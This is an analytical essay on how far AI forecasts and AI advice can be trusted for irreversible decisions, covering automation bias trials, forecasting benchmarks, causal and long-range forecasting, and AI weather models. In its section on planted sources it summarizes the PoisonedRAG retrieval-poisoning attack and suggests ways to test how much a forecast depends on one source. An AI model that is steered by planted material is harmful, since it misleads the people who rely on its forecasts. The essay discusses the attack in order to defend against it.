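*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which pathologists made 5,264 assessments with AI help. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of them. In 12 of those, or 0.2% of all assessments, a pathologist adopted the error and became less accurate. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, AI-supported breast screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common with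 AI support. Automation bias may have caused some errors in these trials, but those errors did not outweigh the benefits of an accurate system.

That is less comfort to a town, which decides only once and can't offset one bad error against many better decisions.

In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors copied from an AI's reports in ordinary practice. In a trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two Chinese hospitals, a chatbot interviewed patients and gave specialists a report with a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. A statistical classifier could not reliably distinguish notes doctors wrote after reading a report from notes they wrote without one, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans.

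This is good evidence that doctors did not simply copy the reports. It is much weaker evidence that they would catch a serious error, because the researchers did not plant any and the doctors' notes openly disagreed with the reports in at most 5.7% of cases. The doctors spent an average of 15 seconds on each report.

Public officials also seem to defer to algorithmic tools less than critics fear. In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow interviewed officials who use these tools and found that most combined the output with their own judgment. Ignoring the tool was the next most common response, and deference was rare. But these are the officials' own accounts, and few people would describe themselves as deferring to a machine.

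People who use advice selectively may also use it unfairly. In Dutch experiments, participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher it concerned belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert made no significant difference. A repeat with 1,345 civil servants did not find this bias, perhaps because a recent scandal over a discriminatory algorithm had made them more careful. A council might similarly accept a flood forecast with little scrutiny if it concerned a district the council already wanted to clear.

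The best direct comparison for national security is by Kahn and colleagues, who asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. The cadets then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. On the easier images, where participants could check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public.

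Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When it was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of following it, compared with 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as skill at the task. Cadets also paid more attention to whether the adviser had been through extensive testing. Training may explain the difference, but so may the kind of person who goes to West Point or the fact that the public took the survey three years earlier.

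Both groups failed to switch after correct advice in about 45% of trials, though some participants may just have been confident in their first answer. Doctors can also underuse good advice. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult written cases, doctors without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes two later trials in which AI improved doctors' performance, but doctors using AI still did not clearly beat the AI alone. Giving people the final word can make decisions worse on average if the model is better than they are.

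### Ways to reduce over-reliance

People who form their own judgment before seeing the forecast have something to compare it with, but the measured advantage is modest. One trial in *AI Consilium* (2026) tested showing doctors the AI's opinion before or after they made their own diagnosis, and both improved on conventional resources. The cadets and the public also judged first and mostly resisted bad advice, but no group in that experiment saw the advice first, so it can't show whether the order helped. The main benefit may be the written record. If two hydrologists put the chance of a flood at 10% before they learn that the AI gives 30%, the council can see the disagreement and ask about it. If they had seen the 30% first, they might have settled on 25% without realizing why.

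Explanations can make people worse at catching an AI's errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and with help from a language model, which raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. When they judged that a source cited by the model supported its answer, they adopted correct advice more often (77% compared with 34%) but resisted incorrect advice less often (35% compared with 92%). In another randomized study, by Jabbour and colleagues, visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased AI recommendations.

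Citations made the physicians more trusting in general, without making them much better at telling good advice from bad. This matters for AI forecasts, which often come with long lists of reasons and sources. A forecast with 212 sources looks well supported even if all of them address the wrong question. It would be safer to have someone check whether the sources justify the probability than to rely on how many there are.

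Another approach is to replace recommendations with alerts. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues ran an experiment with about 300 chess players from 55 countries. At critical moments, the software either showed the best move or only flagged the position as important. Players who saw the best move usually played it, but then made more mistakes on the following moves, when they had no help. Alerts improved the immediate move less but led to stronger play afterward. For expert players, alerts provided more than 70% of the benefit of recommendations.

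The chess software was almost always right, so the experiment shows that alerts keep people thinking, but not that they help people catch errors. Novices also benefited less from the alerts. A town could similarly alert its experts when the river needs a fresh assessment, and show them the AI's probability only after they have estimated their own.

A second reviewer should help if the two work independently. If one person catches 31% of one kind of error, as in the hardest part of the annotation experiment, two independent people would catch $1 - 0.69^2$, or about 52%. If both have seen the same AI suggestion, they are likely to miss some of the same errors, and the real figure will be lower. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between such reviewers can make the results look more reliable than they are. None of these experiments measured the effect of adding a second human reviewer.

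The evidence on whether more time helps people catch errors is mixed. When Rosbach and colleagues limited the time for half of the images, experts did not abandon correct answers for faulty advice more often, but the resulting errors were larger, and the experts gave the AI's estimate more weight. In the annotation experiment, people who spent longer on the task missed fewer errors but also rejected more correct figures. Extra time is probably most useful when people can spend it gathering new evidence, which Petrov could not do, rather than rechecking the same number.

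In the annotation experiment, participants reported fewer errors when they had to do the extra work of supplying the correct figure for each one. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no measurable difference. Many institutions ask officials for a written justification only when they override a system, which makes agreeing easier. Asking for the same justification either way would remove that incentive. Beck and colleagues also found that people skeptical of AI caught more errors, so a council might include at least one skeptic among its reviewers, although skeptics also reject more correct output.

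### Reviewing a forecast before an irreversible action

An air defense crew can't commission a second opinion while a missile may be approaching. It has to rely on precautions taken beforehand, such as installing a separate sensor and training with false alarms. A town planning a relocation has months, and doctors considering whether to withdraw life support can often wait for another assessment. Several weeks of work by independent hydrologists would cost the town very little compared with the 100 it would spend on moving, so it can combine blind first estimates, a second reviewer and time to investigate disagreements.

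What happens after an objection matters as much as who reviews the forecast. Suppose the AI gives a 60% chance of a flood, but one such forecast in ten is badly wrong and the true chance is 5%. If the reviewers reject a faulty forecast and the town stays for good, it saves 80 on average, because staying costs $0.05 \times 400 = 20$ instead of 100. If they reject a sound forecast, the town loses 140, because staying costs 240. Let $r$ be the share of faulty forecasts that the reviewers reject, and $s$ the share of sound ones. The average gain from giving them a veto is

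$$0.1 \times 80r - 0.9 \times 140s = 8r - 126s.$$

Reviewers who catch 80% of the faulty forecasts would still do more harm than good if they rejected more than about 5% of the sound ones, and few of the people in these experiments could tell the two apart that well.

Now suppose an objection leads to the year of study described earlier, after which the town decides again. If one sixth of the flood risk falls in the coming year, waiting costs $10 + 150p$ on average, where $p$ is the true chance of a flood. If the forecast was faulty, waiting costs 17.5, which saves 82.5 over moving at once. If the forecast was sound, waiting costs 100, the same as moving, so a mistaken objection costs nothing on average. The average gain is then $8.25r$.

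Reviewers with the power to pause the relocation can therefore be useful even if they are poor at recognizing sound forecasts. This holds only if the study is informative and the flood is unlikely to come within the year. If the whole 60% chance of a flood fell in the coming year, waiting would cost 250, and a mistaken objection would be disastrous.

The council could test how well its reviewers catch errors by giving them past forecasts for other rivers, some of them deliberately altered, and counting how many faulty and sound ones they reject. The altered forecasts should include errors of 10 points as well as 40, since the larger ones are much easier to notice.

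## Whether a good forecasting record carries over to one-off decisions

A council that tests its reviewers will also want to test the forecaster, and the obvious evidence is its record. AI systems have answered thousands of questions about elections, prices, armed conflicts and sports, and the best do about as well as the best human forecasters. But hardly any of those questions were about events like a flood that would destroy a town. The council has to judge how good the record is and how much of that skill would carry over to forecasting such a flood.

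### ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments

The two main public tests both use questions about events that haven't happened yet. Several earlier claims that AI had matched superforecasters were based on questions about past events, where a web search can turn up an article that reveals the answer.

ForecastBench sets 500 questions per round. Software generates half of them, the "dataset" questions, from series such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of violent events. The other half, the "market" questions, come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, where a crowd has already estimated the probability of the event. The organizers draw up the questions ten days before the forecasts are due and give entrants the crowd's probability, or market price, from that day. On market questions, they subtract the market's squared error from the forecaster's so that nobody is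 penalized just for getting harder questions.

In *ForecastBench* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096 on 200 questions. The best language model scored 0.122, about the same as the general public. By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, could no longer statistically distinguish several systems from the superforecasters. The leading system, from the startup Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, which means that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one, in the same direction, 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16. Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none, but the institute says the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

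Metaculus, a forecasting site, runs a live contest between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. In the spring 2026 round, the bots answered 297 questions and the professionals answered 99 of them. The organizers picked the ten bots by their results on the other questions, so a bot couldn't get onto the team through lucky answers to the shared ones. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it. The bots answered in the last hour and a half, without seeing the professionals' forecasts. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' probabilities, and the bots' score was

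$$100 \times \ln\frac{\text{bots' probability for what happened}}{\text{professionals' probability for what happened}}.$$

A negative average means that the professionals won.

| Round | Bots' average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
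| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), the source of the summer figures, reports a p-value of 0.935 for the remaining gap. With a gap of 0.26, that implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so either side could have a modest lead that the contest was too small to detect. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

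### The dispute over parity

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the ForecastBench result in *Not So Fast*. Its main objection is that the humans' scores are out of date. Thirty-nine superforecasters answered a single round of questions in July 2024, mostly working alone and with little chance to update their forecasts. Good Judgment says that superforecasters normally discuss and revise their forecasts, and that teams do better than individuals. The AI entrants have kept improving and have answered different questions.

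The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its statistical link between the two sets of questions becomes less reliable over time, and it has announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. Until those results are out, the Metaculus contest is the better guide on this point, because its professionals forecast at the same time as the bots and can talk to each other. Good Judgment cites those professionals' large earlier leads, but the leads nearly disappeared in the two 2026 rounds.

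The company also thinks the questions are too easy to look up. Two of the market questions asked whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, whereas the company's clients tend to ask about new geopolitical situations with little data. This objection matters more for a council, since it would remain even if the superforecasters took part again.

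Another problem is that forecasters see the market price. According to Good Judgment, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had been given, so it may have done little more than repeat them. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum analysis, compared 527 ForecastBench entries with the market price and found that 442 did significantly worse. None did reliably better after adjusting for the number of comparisons.

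The count of 442 is a little unfair to the entrants. According to Dominus's account of the scoring, it compares their entries with the market price on the day the forecasts were due, but the price they had been given was ten days older. Of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard, 204 did no better than they would have by copying that older price.

The benchmark also reports scores on a scale where always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Copying the older price would score 70.9 on market questions, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi's system. These are the only two entries with a reasonably clear edge over the market, and the superforecasters' edge is based on 57 questions. The humans also saw the price, and some mentioned it in their written reasons.

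When the institute gave its own simple test models the questions without the market price, they scored 51.5, barely better than always answering 50%. With the price, they scored 68.1. Much of a typical system's record may therefore come from the crowd that set the price. No market has priced the river town's flood, so the council would be using the system without that help. The 51.5 is probably too pessimistic for a full forecasting system, since the test models couldn't search the news, but a council should still ask a vendor how its system does on questions that no market has priced.

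Good Judgment also describes a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system only matched the market in forecasting the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. The AI's written reasons showed that it relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025, for example, they were certain of a rate cut while the market and the AI were less sure.

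Many of the people in this dispute have a financial interest in it. Good Judgment's business depends on human forecasts, and startups such as Cassi, Mantic, FutureSearch and Preseen depend on AI ones. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best humans. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he now thinks they are close, and notes that bots held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's open summer tournament in August. Astral Codex Ten reports that a few top superforecasters were no longer confident they could beat the bots, which is more persuasive because it goes against their own interest.

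On short-term questions of the usual kind, the best AI systems are at least close to the best human forecasters in accuracy. If a council's question is of that kind, it has little reason to prefer a human forecaster to one of these systems on accuracy alone.

### Conditional and causal questions

Forecasting tournaments usually test predictions of what will happen, but someone deciding whether to act often needs to know what will happen *if* they act. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) points out that a decision-maker who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a given action would change that chance. It recommends asking for conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an event if something else takes place.

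Moving the town wouldn't affect whether the river floods, so a flood forecast doesn't need to account for the move. But the council would also want to know the effects of moving, such as how many residents would follow the town to its new site. Similarly, a health ministry would want to know whether closing the borders would stop an outbreak, and a general would want to know whether a first strike would prevent a war or start one.

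AI systems seem to be worse at questions about combinations of events and at conditional questions. In the 2024 ForecastBench paper, adding questions about combinations widened the gap between people and models, with superforecasters scoring 0.076 and the best model 0.130. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports, from conversations with the Forecasting Research Institute, that about a year earlier the institute had tested AI systems on conditional questions. The systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions, almost as though they didn't fully grasp the idea of a condition. The institute's researchers expect gradual improvement. They thought current systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, but wouldn't say how they compared with an average smart person. A new benchmark should give a better measure within a few months.

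Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead someone who wants to know what an action would cause. Suppose a country has 100 river towns. Twenty have cracked levees and a 60% chance of a flood, and the other 80 have sound levees and a 10% chance. Councils tend to know about cracks, so 15 of the towns with cracked levees relocate and only five of the others do. On average, floods hit 47.5% of the sites that the 20 relocated towns left and about 13% of the 80 towns that stayed. A forecaster asked for the chance of a flood if a town relocates would correctly say 47.5%, although moving people has no effect on the river.

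Alexander suggests that AI could deal with this by forecasting every combination of the relevant background facts. Ten yes-or-no facts make 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human team but feasible for an AI. In the example, the forecaster would give separate probabilities for towns with cracked and sound levees, and the apparent effect of moving would disappear. This works only if someone thinks to include the levees. At least one company does something similar, but there are no studies of how well it works.

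Nobody can check a causal forecast directly in real life, because the town either moves or stays. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore uses Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which computer-controlled civilizations build cities, trade and fight. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) stop a game at turn 60, give the forecaster a report on the state of the world and ask about later turns. They can then load the saved game, change one thing and replay it to see what happens with and without the change.

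In their first trials, they switched a civilization's government to a republic or added 500 gold to its treasury. All nine models they examined forecast better when told about the change, with average improvements ranging from 0.013 to 0.062 across models. The forecasts could still be poor. Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score on questions about the switch to a republic was 0.360, which is worse than always saying 50%. Its score on ordinary questions was 0.169, and wording these as conditionals without changing anything in the game made almost no difference.

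Lee and colleagues describe these trials as demonstrations. The game's civilizations follow fixed rules and don't adapt to an opponent as people do. Across 30 models, the ranking on the game's yes-or-no questions correlated at only 0.43 with the ranking on ForecastBench's dataset questions. Skill in one setting carries over only partly to the other, even when the question type is the same.

### Long horizons

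Questions in the Metaculus contest resolve within a few months, but most of the river town's risk lies beyond the coming year, where the forecaster has almost no record.

In the game, the nine models' average Brier score rose from 0.205 for forecasts 30 turns ahead to 0.264 for forecasts 210 turns ahead, which is slightly worse than always saying 50%. The models made almost no errors when asked about turn 60 itself, so they had read the reports correctly. Game turns can't be converted into days on a river, but a council can't assume that a score earned over three months will hold for ten years.

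Buying the most capable model may not help either. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked roughly 30 models for ranges instead of yes-or-no probabilities, and measured the correlation between a model's general ability and the accuracy of its ranges. A correlation of +1 would mean that more capable models always did better, and −1 that they always did worse. In the strategy game, the correlation fell from +0.67 at the shortest horizon to −0.42 at the longest.

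They simulated 50 epidemics to find the cause. In each, cases grew exponentially until a public health measure brought them down. The models received only the rising part, as unlabeled numbers, and the more capable models gave worse forecasts (correlation −0.62). When the numbers rose in a straight line before a similar drop, the more capable models did better (+0.61). The problem arises when growth accelerates and then reverses, because more capable models detect the exponential trend sooner and raise the top of their forecast range to follow it.

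The same thing happened with real data on COVID-19, house prices and hyperinflation. The researchers had picked these cases because the growth trend broke, which makes the effect look more common than it is. For measles, they avoided this problem by using every usable season in the US states from 1928 to 1962. More capable models forecast measles better two weeks ahead (+0.64) but worse 20 weeks ahead (−0.41). Influenza, which overshoots less, showed no such reversal.

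Naming the country and the starting date helped for COVID-19, where it reversed the effect, possibly because the models remembered what had happened there, but it made no difference for hyperinflation. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, it wrote that a currency reform might stabilize them but still followed the trend, and its middle estimates were about seven million times too high.

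Scores on yes-or-no questions don't reveal this kind of error. Suppose two forecasters both give a 40% chance that weekly cases will exceed 1,000. One thinks there is a 10% chance of more than 5,000 cases, and the other a 10% chance of more than 5 million. They get the same Brier score, but a government that believed the second might take drastic, permanent steps that the first forecast would never justify. In the strategy game, the more capable models that did worse on ranges did better on yes-or-no questions (+0.45), so a leaderboard using only those questions would have ranked them higher.

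The more capable models' high estimates came closer to the peaks of the worst measles seasons, and these models lost accuracy mainly in the many ordinary seasons. An agency that cares mostly about the worst season might accept that trade-off. A river's flood peaks don't grow exponentially, so this weakness matters less to the town than to a health ministry or a central bank.

### Forecasts of AI progress

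Good forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Alexander gives an example from summer 2026, when top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a prize of $1 million, and AI has since solved one of them.

If an event forecast at 5% happens, that single miss is evidence of bad forecasting, though not proof. The event would have been ten times as likely if the right probability had been 50%, so anyone who had considered both figures plausible should now lean strongly toward 50%.

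The other misses strengthen the case because most were in the same direction. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and concluded that almost everyone had expected too little progress, with superforecasters and the public furthest off. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of the year, and by Todd's count they passed that figure by July. These misses aren't independent, since one general mistake about the speed of progress could explain most of them. But a shared mistake is easier to correct for. Someone who uses these forecasters to predict AI capabilities should probably shift their estimates toward faster progress, at least until the forecasts stop erring in the same direction.

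Forecasts of more distant milestones have no such record. Sarma and colleagues note that the field lacks resolved forecasts for checking calibration. Forecasts also depend heavily on the question asked. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor.

If forecasters underestimate how soon people will be able to do serious harm with a model, a developer deciding whether to release its weights will think the release is safer than it is, and the release can't be reversed.

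### Rare disasters

The worst irreversible losses usually have low probabilities, and forecasting scores reveal little about how accurate low probabilities are. Suppose a forecaster says 1% when the true chance is 3%. By the formula for the expected Brier score, the error adds

$$(0.01-0.03)^2 = 0.0004.$$

If a forecaster made an error that worsened its score by 0.0004 on every question about a rare disaster, and one question in 20 was of that kind, its average score would worsen by only 0.00002. The superforecasters' edge over the market on ForecastBench is 0.0173, about 43 times the error's effect on a single question.

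An error in the forecast can have a large effect on a decision. Suppose a dam upstream of the river town might fail, causing a loss of 5,000, and relocating would cost 100 and avoid the whole loss. Relocating is then worthwhile if the chance of failure is above 2%. If the forecast is 1%, the council will stay, but if the true chance is 3%, staying costs 150 on average, compared with 100 for relocating.

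Finding the error would take a great many cases. In 100 comparable cases, a 1% chance produces one disaster on average and a 3% chance produces three, and luck could easily account for the difference. Suppose a regulator wants an 80% chance of catching the error, and is willing to accuse an accurate forecaster wrongly 5% of the time. With a one-sided test, the usual approximation for the number of cases it needs is

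$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.01 \times 0.99} + 0.842\sqrt{0.03 \times 0.97}}{0.03-0.01}\right)^2 \approx 240.$$

Over 240 cases, the forecasts would predict an average of 2.4 disasters, while the true average would be 7.2. A single town would need centuries to collect such a record. A national agency could pool 240 rivers in one year, but one storm can flood many rivers at once, so it would have far fewer than 240 independent cases. The rivers would also have to be similar enough for a forecasting error on one to be evidence about the others.

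A stricter score doesn't solve the problem. Under the logarithmic score that Metaculus uses, a forecaster who gives a disaster a 1% chance when the correct figure is 3% loses 110 points relative to an accurate rival if the disaster happens, and gains two if it doesn't. The average loss is about 1.3 points, five times the gap between professionals and bots in summer 2026. But almost all of that loss comes from the few cases in which disaster strikes, so people would have to wait for about as many cases as before.

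Large penalties like this also change how developers build their systems. In a survey after Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament, 38% of the winning bot makers said they limited their bots' probabilities, for example by setting a minimum. This protects a bot from a ruinous penalty for one mistake, but it also means that a stated 2% could be the bot's minimum rather than its estimate. A bot with that minimum would give 2% even to a dam with a one-in-a-million chance of failing. A council should ask whether such a limit exists before comparing a low forecast with a low threshold.

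Simulations can produce many rare events. Lee and colleagues describe an analysis of how often a civilization's treasury in the strategy game fell below a level that a model had given it only a 10% chance of falling below. At the longest horizons, this happened about half the time, so the models were badly overconfident there. A researcher could discover this in an afternoon instead of waiting decades. Lee and colleagues suggest trying simulated epidemics next. A detailed flood simulator could test a forecaster in the same way, but it would reproduce its designers' mistakes about the river. A learned model may also never have seen anything like a real weather extreme.

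### Checks that need no outcome

Some errors can be found before the outcome is known, by checking whether the answers to related questions are consistent. The AI forecast gives the river town a 5% chance of a flood in the coming year and a 25% chance of a first flood later. If the council asks the same system for the chance of any flood, the answer should be 30%. The chance of no flood should be 70%, and the chance of water reaching five meters shouldn't be higher than the chance of it reaching four.

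A natural measure of how badly answers conflict is the profit a bettor could guarantee by trading on them. Suppose the system gives a 40% chance of any flood, but still gives 5% for an early flood and 25% for a late one. A bettor could sell it a bet for 40 that pays 100 if any flood comes, then buy from it a bet for 5 that pays 100 if the flood is early and a bet for 25 that pays 100 if it is late. The payouts would cancel out whether or not a flood came, and the bettor would keep 10.

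Daniel Paleka and colleagues automated this test for language models in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2025). Their software generates sets of logically related questions, collects the model's answers and calculates the profit available. Models with more consistent answers tended to have better Brier scores once the outcomes were known. This makes the test useful for long-range questions, and the researchers released a set of questions that won't resolve until 2028.

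A forecaster can still pass every such test and be wrong. One that gives every river a 30% chance of a flood and a 70% chance of none is consistent, but its forecasts don't show which rivers are more likely to flood. A developer could also adjust a system's answers until they add up, which would remove the warning sign without improving the forecasts. Consistency checks are best for rejecting a forecaster. If the council asks for the total in three different wordings and gets 22%, 30% and 41%, it shouldn't base a relocation on a margin of 5 points.

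The town can also check whether the system's forecasts are consistent with its answers to direct questions. When Merrill and colleagues asked models directly about the hyperinflation data, the models' answers identified the crisis in 46 of 48 attempts, yet their forecasts still showed prices rising as before. A hydrologist could check the town's forecast for the same fault by asking the system what would make a flood less likely and then checking whether the probability reflects those factors.

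### Planted and slanted sources

A system that searches the news can also pick up false or one-sided material, and a relocation gives people reasons to supply it. The owner of the new site would profit from a higher flood forecast, and residents who want to stay would prefer a lower one.

Weak evidence could be enough to change the decision. A probability of 30% means odds of 3 to 7, and the 25% threshold means odds of 1 to 3. The forecast would fall to the threshold if the system judged the evidence in an article to be 1.3 times as likely if no flood is coming as if one is. A plausible report about a strengthened levee could easily have that effect.

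ForecastBench's simple test models scored much better when given market prices, which is the most direct evidence that one input can move a forecast. Those prices were not manipulated, but a few large bets can shift the price in a thinly traded market, and the forecasts of a system that relies on that price would shift with it.

Planted text can also change a model's answers. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Wei Zou and colleagues added five false passages per question to a database of millions of texts that a language model could search, and the model gave the answer they wanted about 90% of the time. The questions had fixed factual answers, and newer systems may be harder to manipulate. A forecaster that reads dozens of articles might also give less weight to each. But shifting a probability by 5 points is a much smaller task than making a model state a falsehood.

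Forecasts also go wrong because of ordinary mistakes in reading sources. Bot makers in the Metaculus tournaments have repeatedly found that their bots mistook an open question for a settled one and then gave a nearly certain forecast. The maker of one leading bot traced an 80-point loss on a single question to a mix-up over units.

Which search service a forecaster uses seems to matter little when nobody is trying to mislead the forecaster. In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus ran eleven bots that used the same language model with different search arrangements, and their average scores were close. The averages don't show whether individual forecasts agreed, and nobody in the tournament had the motive to mislead the bots that a landowner hoping to sell to a town might have.

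Before deciding, the council can test how far a single source could move the forecast. It can have the system repeat the forecast with each important source left out, and again with an invented report added in a private test. It can also ask for a forecast based only on the river gauge records, which outsiders would find harder to slant. If leaving out one article lowers the forecast from 30% to below 25%, the decision depends on that article, and someone should check its claims by inspecting the levee.

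## Whether AI weather models can foresee record-breaking events

Weather forecasting provides the best evidence on whether people can trust a learned model to predict events more extreme than any in its training data. Thousands of places set records every year, and researchers can check forecasts within days and compare the AI with physics-based models that forecast the same events.

Physics-based models calculate the next state of the atmosphere from equations that hold at 45°C as well as at 35°C. AI weather models such as FGN learn instead from about 40 years of reconstructed past weather, mainly the ERA5 dataset, which contains few examples of the most extreme events.

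The way developers trained the first AI weather models was another reason to expect failure. These models produced a single forecast, and training minimized its average squared error. Suppose a city's record is 40°C, and tomorrow has a 10% chance of reaching 43°C and a 90% chance of reaching 35°C. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average, 35.8°C, so even a model that had learned the probabilities perfectly would not show the 10% chance of a record.

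### Training without the strongest storms

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested how a model performs when its training data contains no strong storms. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. They retrained an early AI model, FourCastNet, without data in which air pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Lower pressure means a stronger storm, so this removed nearly all cyclones of Category 3 and above, and a quarter of the training data in total. For comparison, they trained one version on all the data and another with a random quarter removed but the strong storms kept.

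The test covered 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. The two versions trained on strong storms forecast the intensification fairly well, though they made the storms somewhat too weak. The version trained without them failed to forecast it. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, that version forecast that the storm would weaken and then slowly recover to about Category 3, but Lee reached Category 5. Nothing in its output signaled a problem. It was about as accurate as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of storms, so the usual scores would not have revealed the fault.

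The model did better when Sun and colleagues removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, the western Pacific, in its training data. It still forecast that storms there would intensify, and for 3 of the 13 test storms it did about as well as the version trained on all the storms. Strong storms outside the tropics didn't help, although their pressure was just as low, because different physical processes drive them. A model can apparently forecast a local record if it has learned from a similar event somewhere else.

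*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* examines the heavy rain that flooded Dubai in April 2024. The rainfall was about twice the largest amount in the training data for the region, yet two AI models, GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS, forecast it up to eight days ahead. According to *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), the researchers attribute the models' success to similar events elsewhere in the training data.

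Another experiment suggests that learned models can exceed the extremes in their training data. The developers of StormGen, a model that generates rainstorms, trained it without the 96 most extreme storm periods, including Hurricane Harvey. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) reports that StormGen still produced many storms beyond the cutoff for exclusion. However, the developers gave it each storm's initial rainfall and set it to produce extreme storms, so it didn't have to forecast whether one was coming.

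### Physics-based models and record-breaking weather

One model and 20 cyclones are a narrow basis for a general conclusion. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) used a much larger sample in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They identified every case in 2018 and 2020 where heat, cold or wind on land outside Antarctica broke the local record for that calendar month set between 1979 and 2017. For 2020 alone, ERA5 contained 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, counting each grid cell and time separately.

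One study compared three AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi) with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. Most of the AI models were more accurate than HRES on average across all weather. For record-breaking events, however, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time, with the largest advantage in the first few days. The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be. Their errors also grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the old record, as though the forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data.

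Zhang and colleagues mainly judged the AI models against ERA5, and HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis, its estimate of conditions at the start of each forecast. HRES also outperformed versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather that the team judged against the operational analysis. The researchers concluded that AI models have a structural problem with unprecedented weather and advised forecasting centers to keep running physics-based models alongside them.

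### The forecaster's dilemma

Judging forecasts only on the occasions when a record was broken rewards a forecaster who always predicts one, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. Take 100 days like the one described above, on ten of which the temperature reaches 43°C. Someone who forecasts 43°C every day makes no error on those ten days, while the forecast that minimizes average squared error over all 100 days, 35.8°C, is 7.2 degrees too low. Over all 100 days, though, always forecasting 43°C gives an average squared error of 57.6, ten times the 5.76 from always forecasting 35.8°C.

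It could also explain the apparent cap. A forecast of 35.8°C is off by 7.2 degrees if the temperature reaches 43°C and by 10.2 degrees if it reaches 46°C. Looking only at the larger records therefore makes the forecast seem worse, even if it was the correct average of the possible temperatures every time.

Zhang and colleagues knew about this problem, so they also counted false alarms, and HRES still did better. When they compared GraphCast and HRES only on occasions when both had forecast a record, they got a similar result from a much smaller sample.

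Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, a paper whose authors include the lead author of the earlier study, show how much the choice of score matters. They compared HRES with Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and a newer AI model, Aurora, on records over land in 2022, from one to ten days ahead, using the operational analysis as the reference for all four. Their miss and false alarm rates imply the following counts for every 100 heat records that occurred:

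| Model | Records forecast correctly | Records missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 | 82 | 18 |

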